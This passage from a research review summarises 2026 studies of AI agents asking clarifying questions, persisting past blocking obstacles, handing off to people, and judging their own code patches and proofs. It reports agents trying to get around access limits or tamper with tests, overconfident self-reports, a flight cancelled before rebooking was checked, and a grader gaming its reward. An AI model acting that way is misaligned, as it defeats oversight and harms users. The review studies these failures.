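Comparisons between models are more informative because they come closer to holding ability fixed. GPT-5.4 passed 86% of the database tasks with full information but 17% when it had to ask for what was missing, while Opus 4.6 passed 91% and 39%. Ability can explain only a small part of the 22-point difference between the models when they had to ask. The rest could come from how well they notice missing information, word their questions, or work an answer into a half-finished task, which an agent with full information never has to do.

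HiL-Bench also has no tasks that the agent should complete without asking questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask only when a question is worthwhile, and tests it on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question for 86% of the vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering for 84% of all instructions. This is better evidence of selective asking, although the gaps were in the instructions themselves, so the agent did not have to discover them during a long task.

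### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can be confident in every action it takes and still do the wrong task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six versions in which something was vague or missing, for 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, such as which files were off limits, completion fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73 percentage points.

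An agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish without difficulty, so it has little reason to ask. The agents in these runs received no replies to their questions. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, replies would allow agents to complete unfinished work, but most of the violations would remain.

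How often an agent asks also depends on the harness, the software around the model, and in these runs it varied more between harnesses than between models. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, instead attributes the tendency to ask mainly to the model. Claude Haiku asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. But in the same study, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in the open-source OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes the option to ask more prominent. A low rate of questions may therefore reflect the harness more than the model's self-knowledge.

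A single confidence score can fail to distinguish a hard task from a vague one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had models rate the two kinds of doubt separately at every step. The model first rates its request uncertainty from 0 to 1, where 0 means the request leaves nothing open, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and states its action confidence, the chance that this action brings the task closer to completion. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask the user for clarification.

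An agent told to buy "a shirt" may be certain that the next click will add a shirt to the basket. It then has high action confidence but also high request uncertainty, because the user hasn't given a size.

Matsnev compared this method with two simpler ones. In the first, the model stated a single confidence at each step and the harness then discarded it. In the second, the harness kept the confidence and its explanation visible to the model. Five models tried up to 100 tasks with each method on each of five benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that covered online shopping and simulated household chores, Matsnev removed details from half of the requests. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the complete version.

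F1 in the table is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but here it is calculated over whole tasks. Recall is the share of vague requests for which the model asked a question, and precision is the share of tasks where the model asked a question that had a vague request. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Measure | One confidence, discarded | One confidence, kept | Two separate ratings |
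|---|---|---|---|
| F1, chores | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| F1, shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Right choice whether to ask, chores | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Right choice whether to ask, shopping | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| Task success, all five benchmarks | 28.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

The separate ratings clearly improved the models' decisions about whether to ask, but they remained poor. Half of the requests were vague, so an agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67 and make the right choice 50% of the time. The new method did better than such an agent on chores, though only slightly by F1, and worse on shopping.

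### Capability dilution

Task success fell slightly as the methods required more self-assessment. Matsnev calls this capability dilution. On this account, a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning at each step, so every extra judgement about itself leaves less for the task. Matsnev looked at tasks that the agent failed with the two ratings but completed with the simplest method. In the failed runs, the agent often wrote at length about whether the request was vague and then gave only a cursory reason for its action. GPT-5.1's success fell from 32% to 19% on simulated websites and from 32% to 26% on ordinary shopping tasks. On chores, which are more structured, it stayed at about 58%.

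The account is plausible, but the overall decline is weak evidence for it. With at most 2,500 runs per method, a difference of 1.6 points could easily arise by chance. The method with two ratings also requires the agent to ask when request uncertainty is high, so it changes what the agent does as well as how much it writes. Needless questions could lower success even if the model reasoned as well as before.

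Better decisions about when to ask did not reliably lead to better work. Averaged over the five models, success with vague requests stayed at about 10% on shopping tasks and fell from 41% to 37% on chores, even though asking about a vague request always brought the missing details. Individual models moved in opposite directions. On shopping tasks with vague requests, GLM-4.7's F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.76 and its success rose from 11% to 19%. On chores with vague requests, DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.72 and its success fell from 54% to 23%.

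Matsnev suggests training models to distinguish the two kinds of doubt so that they don't need long instructions. It would be cheaper to have a second model rate the request, which would also let the first model use its reasoning for the task.

### When an answer still helps

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, an input such as the data source, or a constraint from each task. They supplied the missing detail later, without waiting for the agent to ask, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model usually took when nothing was missing. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts.

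| Tasks | Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks | goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool-use tasks | input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Software repair | goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Software repair | input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Software repair | constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

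In the short tasks, supplying the goal at 10% of the run was almost as good as supplying it at the start, but most of the benefit had gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues explain this by how far the agent has already committed itself. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail, then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If 60% of the actions so far depended on the goal, learning the goal now can provide at most 40% of the benefit of knowing it from the start. A wrong goal affects nearly every step the agent takes, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use it.

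The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier actions. Code changes can often be undone, which may be why late answers were still useful in software repair. Supplying the goal, input or constraint raised success there by 12 to 25 points, even 90% of the way through the run. This contradicts the summary by Gulati and colleagues, which states that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

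These figures are rough, because each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task. In two rows, an answer 10% of the way through the run did better than full information from the start, which is probably noise. Some software tasks normally took a single action, so all five points fell at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they are.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked for information unprompted in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, but they base this on results pooled from all the benchmarks. In the office tasks alone, the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference, and even agents that had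 it from the start succeeded only 20% of the time.

Asking more often was not associated with better results either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

An agent also can't always ask its questions early. In HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 could find few of the gaps until it had looked at the database. An agent repairing the shop can ask about automatic refunds before it touches any code, but it may not learn that the shop has two conflicting lists of orders until it has opened both. An agent should therefore settle the goal at the start and ask other questions as soon as they come up.

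### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask real users a question, based on about 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of its turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

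Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The increase could also arise without any self-knowledge, because complex tasks take more steps. An agent that stopped to ask at random on 1% of its steps would ask in about 5% of five-step turns and 16% of eighteen-step turns. Complex tasks also contain more choices that are the user's to make. The data do not show whether the users' answers improved the work.

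Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the kind most of these experiments create. Another 12% were to request missing passwords or access, without which the agent may be unable to continue even if it understands the request.

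## Stopping when only outside help can fix the problem

Sometimes a request is clear and within an agent's abilities, but the agent is blocked by a problem in its environment that only a person can fix, such as a missing password. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stop and report the problem in these cases in *Knowing When to Stop*. They use "over-persistence" to describe an agent continuing after its own results have shown that it needs outside help. The "evidence-action gap" is the mismatch between what the agent has seen and what it does next.

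Suppose that a handoff gets the obstacle removed with probability h, and that the agent then finishes the job with probability s. If the agent would succeed alone with probability p, handing off gives the better chance of success when

h × s > p.

When an agent has no chance of succeeding by carrying on (p = 0), handing off is better if there is any chance of help. If nobody will respond (h = 0), a handoff can't raise the chance of success, but it still saves effort.

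### Repair tasks with a fault added

To build the benchmark ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues started with 102 solvable repair tasks in ten Python projects. They then introduced one of twelve faults, which fall into four kinds.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent can't change the source code | Try permitted fixes, then report what help is needed |
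| Blocked testing | 3 | The agent can't read the tests | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary failure | 2 | Two commands fail, then the system recovers | Try again |
| No bug | 1 | The code already works | Report that the bug is absent |

Eight models attempted the tasks both without a fault and with each applicable fault, for 19,371 runs in all. Each run had a budget of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of the runs with no fault or a temporary one. The agents could run commands, edit files, submit their work and mark it as unverified, so they could always stop honestly, even in runs with no special way to ask for help.

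For each lasting barrier, the researchers wrote rules, hidden from the agents, for when an agent has enough evidence to know that it needs help. A single error is often not enough. If the sandbox, the isolated system where the agent runs commands, stops responding permanently, the rules require three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. A missing software package counts only after the agent has tried and failed to install it.

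In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library, but the source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. The agent had enough evidence that it needed outside help once the system had refused an edit and the agent had either seen who owned the folder or failed to change its permissions. An illustration in the paper places this point at step 5, but in the detailed record the edit was refused at step 12 and the evidence was complete at step 13. The agent then made 67 more calls, some of them retries of the same edit, until its budget ran out.

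### What agents did after the evidence was in

When agents faced lasting barriers with only the basic tools, they collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls. Only 20% of runs ended within ten steps of collecting the evidence, and 34% used up the budget.

The table shows how the models differed and what changed when Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the task to a person. "Budget used up" and "handed off" are shares of the runs that had lasting barriers.

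| Model | Fault-free tasks solved | Calls after evidence, basic tools | Calls after evidence, handoff tool | Budget used up, basic tools | Budget used up, handoff tool | Handed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56 | 14 | 41% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 60 | 29 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
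| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66 | 36 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 68 | 23 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 22 | 18 | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 15 | 14 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Coding ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the two strongest models never used up the budget and the two weakest almost never did. The Qwen models usually submitted their work after a while, and the smaller one nearly always marked it as unverified.

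Models that ran to the limit also differed in how often they repeated commands instead of trying new ones. Once there was evidence that the sandbox had permanently stopped responding, 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's.

Some agents also made undesired requests, meaning attempts to get around access limits or tamper with the project's tests. With the basic tools, these appeared in 3.8% of runs with lasting barriers, and in 18% of those by Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them came after the evidence was complete, partly because more than four-fifths of an average run came after that point. The lack of earlier requests still suggests that agents make them only when permitted methods have failed.

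### What the handoff tool changed

The escalation tool ends the run and files a report on the obstacle, the evidence, what the agent tried and what help it needs. According to its instructions, the tool is for lasting problems that the agent can't fix from inside the sandbox. In runs that had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% without it to 6.7% with it, and the mean number of calls after the evidence appeared fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The evidence still appeared after 7.5 steps, so the tool mainly affected what agents did afterwards.

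The tool often helped only partly. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence about the sqlparse folder at step 12 but made 30 more calls before handing off at step 43. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, and the larger Qwen3-Coder model used it in only half of its runs. The tool also didn't help agents recognise that a bug was already absent. With or without it, they correctly reported this and left the code unchanged in about 11% of runs.

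Undesired requests fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%, a larger proportional drop than in calls. This doesn't show that agents chose better at each step. If such requests tend to come late in long runs, ending runs sooner would remove most of them.

The tool reduced wasted effort and undesired requests, but it didn't improve repairs. Success on fault-free tasks was 60.8% without it and 61.3% with it, and success on tasks with temporary faults changed by at most a percentage point. A handoff ended the run and nobody fixed the obstacle, so h was zero.

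### When carrying on is right

An agent that hands off too easily gives up on problems that would have cleared. When the sandbox rejected two calls and then recovered, ten of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a handoff, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the ten had produced a repair. Terra's success on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%, partly because of other differences between runs.

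In all ten runs, the first failure came while the agent was editing a file. In 14 other runs, Terra and Kimi also first met the fault while editing a file, but carried on. All 14 produced a repair, and eight passed the tests. Carrying on was clearly better, because the chance of success was well above zero and nobody was there to answer the handoff.

A task may still be solvable when the evidence points to a lasting barrier. ImpasseBench counts a missing software package as a barrier that needs outside help, but in a later experiment Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 46 of 100 tasks with a package missing and never handed off. Agents in the main experiment also kept working when a package was missing, and only two runs ended in a handoff. Some of what the benchmark scores as over-persistence may therefore have been reasonable effort.

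In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) show more fully what persistence can achieve. They ran twelve newer coding agents on computer-terminal tasks, with and without the security restrictions that companies commonly impose. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the strictest restrictions lowered success from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, while the share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%.

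For 32 of these tasks, the restrictions blocked the standard solution but left another available. Agents still succeeded in 54.5% of runs on them, compared with 70.3% without restrictions. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would have lost some of these successes. Persistence also costs money. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%.

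### A monitor that points to the evidence

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the handoff tool, Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor to its harness. The monitor reads the agent's commands and their results, looking for patterns such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same administrator-owned file. When it finds one, it adds a message that lists these observations and prompts the agent to consider what it can still do. It also offers a partly completed handoff report, but the agent is free to carry on. The monitor responds to events in the current run, not to known weaknesses of the model.

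The researchers tested it on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that they had not used to develop it, each with five lasting barriers. The agent had the handoff tool both with and without the monitor. This time, a script removed the barrier after the first handoff, and the agent resumed work with the steps it had left.

With the monitor, the share of runs with a handoff rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share with a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The improvement came entirely from the extra help, since no run with these barriers succeeded before the script intervened (p was effectively zero). The model got more chances to fix bugs but was no better at fixing them. It made a successful repair after 47% of handoffs without the monitor (39 of 83) and 51% with it (111 of 217). The same model succeeded on about half of fault-free tasks.

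| Barrier (102 runs each) | Handoffs, no monitor | Handoffs, monitor | Repairs, no monitor | Repairs, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code not writable | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Source code not readable | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Whole file system read-only | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| No space left to write | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |

Most of the gain came from the two barriers involving access to source code. The monitor sends no message about a lost sandbox because its rules can't distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one. The agent already handed off in most runs where the sandbox was lost.

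On 149 fault-free tasks, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no messages on these tasks, so the difference must be due to chance. The result still failed a test, set in advance, to rule out a drop of more than three points, because the sample was too small to exclude a drop of almost eleven.

The monitor didn't reduce the total work. Agents took slightly fewer steps before handing off or finishing, but the average run grew from 30 to 32 steps once the resumed work was included. Even without the monitor, this model rarely used up its budget. Its main fault was finishing without asking for the help it needed.

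### What the handoff reports leave out

The script removed the obstacle regardless of what the agent's report said, but a person would need to understand the report. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 reports from the main experiment. It judged 74% sufficient for someone to act on and the rest partly sufficient.

Nearly all the reports fully described the obstacle, the help needed and how to tell when work could resume. But 36% did not fully describe the agent's progress, such as what it had changed, what remained and whether it had tested anything. An engineer who restores access to the shop's payment system also needs to know whether the agent has already changed the code that charges customers.

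Models that handed off often did not always write good reports. Kimi handed off in 82% of its runs with lasting barriers, but only 53% of its reports were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed off in only 20% of such runs, but 87% of its reports were sufficient. Terra, which rated the reports, gave its own the highest rating, 92%. The model names were hidden, but Terra may still have favoured reports written in its own style. The researchers didn't measure whether people would agree with the ratings.

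### Failing to notice or failing to stop

The evidence-action gap can be a failure of monitoring, although it looks like a failure of control because the agent has the evidence and doesn't act on it. ImpasseBench records only that certain results have appeared in the agent's context. A model can have all that evidence and still expect the next command to work, just as a person can read three error messages without concluding that the job is hopeless.

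The effect of the handoff tool favours the control explanation. Agents with the same evidence at the same point stopped much sooner when they had an approved way to do so. Under the earlier rule for when to act, an agent should always keep trying if its training penalises neither failure nor effort. The tool's instructions made a handoff acceptable, but they also described the kind of problem that calls for one, which may have helped agents recognise that they were stuck.

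The monitor's effect is ambiguous too. Its message may have helped the model connect observations scattered over several steps, or it may only have reminded the model that it could hand off. The partly completed report also made handing off easier. Comparing its effect with that of a general reminder sent at the same moments would show whether the evidence in the message mattered. More directly, the researchers could ask each agent, just after the evidence is complete, how likely it is to finish without help. The answers would separate control problems, where an agent answers 5% but carries on, from monitoring problems, where it answers 80%.

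In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed a tool that each task needed and explicitly told agents to judge, before starting, whether the task was feasible. The nine models wrongly went ahead in 24% to 74% of cases. This is a monitoring failure because the agents had been told to check feasibility.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs, then replayed them turn by turn to the same model, asking each time whether it could still finish within the budget. On runs that eventually failed, models answered yes more than 70% of the time, even after 60% of the budget had been used. The researchers calculated that having the harness end each run at the first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the text generated in failed runs and lower overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even a late and unreliable judgement can therefore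 be useful if something acts on it. But many of these runs failed because the tasks were hard, and recognising that is a different problem from recognising an obstacle that only outside help can remove, such as a locked folder.

A model may also contain information about its coming failure that it doesn't report. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes of small models' hidden states predicted which runs would fail. In a text-based crafting game, the probes' AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.86 in the first round for two models. In a shopping task, AUROC for one of those models rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. As with the probes for tool use, these results show that a trained probe can extract the information, but not that the model can use it.

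The clearest evidence of a control failure comes from *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), which had four models manage a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks and write down each week what they thought was going wrong. The models correctly named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Yet two of the four ran up higher costs than a simple ordering rule that used none of the warning signs, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two. They often spent more on protection than it was worth. But choosing how much stock to order is much harder than filing a handoff report, so an agent that fails at the first might still manage the second.

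Timing also matters, because an agent may do damage before it recognises the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that they couldn't book the replacement, so the customer lost the seat even though the agents' reports were accurate.

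*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step and found both kinds of failure. After their first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. Agents repairing software often failed to notice their errors but recovered because the results of their commands exposed the errors. Agents operating computers more often noticed a problem but stayed stuck. A way to hand off the task would help the computer-operating agents more, since an agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to report one.

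## Checking finished work: code patches and mathematical proofs

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after they tried.

Suppose that a share a of a model's first answers is right. Its check rejects a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. Revision repairs a rejected wrong answer with probability r and spoils a rejected right answer with probability b. Accuracy then changes by

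(1 − a) × d × r − a × f × b.

If a model that is right 80% of the time rejects half of its wrong answers and repairs 30% of those, it gains 3 percentage points. If it also rejects a fifth of its right answers and spoils 40% of those, it loses 6.4 points, so checking lowers its accuracy to 76.6%. The more often a model is right at first, the better it must be at telling right answers from wrong ones for checking to help.

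Since 2023, leading coding agents have been bad at judging their own patches, while a model trained to grade proofs has used its own judgments to reach gold-medal scores in mathematics.

### Forecasts before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software repairs that change 107 lines in four files on average. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the code. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it read the record of the run so far. When the work was done, it read the finished patch.

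This second agent could search and read files but not run code, because the researchers did not want it to see test results. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can judge its own kind of work by reading it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Measure | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | average prediction | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
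| | | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | average prediction | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| | | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | average prediction | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |
| | | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident about finished patches, and their estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because 100 tasks gave only 22 to 35 successes per model. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

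Forecasting GPT's overall success rate of 35% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. GPT's own estimates scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it. Gemini and Claude also did worse than such a constant forecast. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

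During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was of little use for predicting failure. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a harness that stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have tended to stop the wrong ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64 halfway through, but that could be chance.

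The Claude Sonnet agents that Barkan and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified instead grew more confident as they worked. This may be because they were rating their own unfinished work, whereas here a separate agent read the record. The wording of the question may also matter. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight recent models controlled agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. As the models worked, their forecasts of how much they would eventually complete fell towards the true figure, but their estimates of how much they had already completed became more inflated and were 11 to 22 points too high in the later stages.

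### How a plausible patch can mislead

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after it, although the patch gave them more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch acts as an anchor, so a model that sees a coherent patch judges whether it looks reasonable, whereas a model without one has to think about what makes the task hard.

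In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that estimated the chance of success before the work gave 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. The agent that read the finished patch described its logic as sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The example is clear, but the overall evidence for anchoring is weak. The differences in AUROC were only 0.02 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Another explanation for overconfidence, from Matsnev, is that an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. That can't be the full explanation, because the reviewing agents in this experiment had written nothing themselves. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain it either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and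 Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches were right more often over the full 100 tasks.

If anchoring is the problem, it should help to have a reviewer read the patch without knowing its intended purpose. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes such a method. One stage uses only the patch and the record of the run to infer what problem the patch seems to address, then compares that with the original request. If the two don't match, the agent gets advice on revising the patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the method raised success by 7.0 points with GPT-5-mini and 3.6 points with MiniMax-2.5. This fits the anchoring account, though the extra chance to revise may have produced part of the gain.

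### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They told the reviewing agent that its job was to find problems, and asked it only afterwards for the probability that the patch was correct. One patch, which turned out to fail, was supposed to make the website OpenLibrary return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line addition looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

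| Model | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug hunt | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt | Fall in confidence, good patches | Fall in confidence, bad patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

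The bug hunt cut calibration error by about a third for GPT and Claude and by a fifth for Gemini. For GPT, however, it lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad patches, so it did little to help tell them apart. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results and converts each stated confidence into an observed frequency, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without any new review. But GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so this low ECE comes mostly from rescaled estimates that are close to its average success rate, like the flattened confidences in the ten-task example.

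For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad patches than on the good ones, as it should if the search had found real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant, so confirming either would take a larger sample.

An ordinary review took about 13 steps and cost $0.23, while a bug hunt took 23 steps and cost $0.52. For GPT, rescaling would have been cheaper and more accurate than the bug hunt. For Claude, the bug hunt may have been worth the extra money, because rescaling can't improve discrimination.

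The experiment did not use any of these estimates to reject or revise a patch, so it tests whether they predict which patches are wrong, but not whether using them improves the patches.

### Training a grader for proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model specifically to check its work. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards a right final answer, but a model can reach one by faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore built a grader that reads a proof without seeing a reference solution:

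1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs and had a model write and refine solutions.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
3. The team trained the grader to list a proof's flaws and then score it. The reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.
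4. This reward had a loophole, because the grader could give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's reports, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same.
5. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score for its report.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

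As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the grader needed new examples. The team had it examine each new proof many times. If the meta-verifier confirmed, by vote, enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no report of a flaw, the proof got 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

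### Rewarding a prover for admitting flaws

Shao and colleagues then used the grader to train a prover, a model that writes proofs. They noticed that when the prover assessed its own proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. They therefore rewarded both the proof and the assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

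The assessment score is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the absolute difference between the prover's score for itself and the grader's score, and the second is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. In the table, an accurate assessment is assumed to be well written too.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
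| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that hasn't solved a problem gets a higher reward for admitting it than for bluffing, but a far higher one for finding and fixing the flaw in its proof. This reward also avoids a weakness of RLCR, which gave agents little reason to work at hard questions. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of solving a problem and can tell whether it has succeeded. Its average reward is 0.316 if it tries and 0.24 if it gives up and says so, a difference of 0.076. Under RLCR, the difference for a question with the same chance of success was only 0.01.

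Unlike RLCR, this reward does not teach a model to state accurate probabilities, because the penalty for a wrong self-assessment grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square. If a prover sees a 60% chance that its proof deserves 1 and a 40% chance that it deserves 0, it does best by giving itself 1. It therefore learns to give the most likely verdict and has no way to express how sure it is. Repeating the check and counting how often the verdict is favourable can recover some of that information.

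### Checking and revising until no flaw remains

The prover can use its own verdicts to revise its proofs. In the simpler procedure, it writes a proof and an assessment, receives both as input, and tries to fix the problems it found. It stops when it gives a proof full marks or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues ran this procedure 32 times on each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Average scores rose substantially as they allowed more attempts.

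For each problem, they also picked the proof that the prover had scored highest. These proofs did much better than the average of the 32, so the prover's scores could separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. But the final grader scored all these proofs, and the prover had been trained to score well with graders of the same kind, so some of this apparent ability could be agreement with the grader's mistakes. Hathidara's training did not reliably improve the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones on household tasks.

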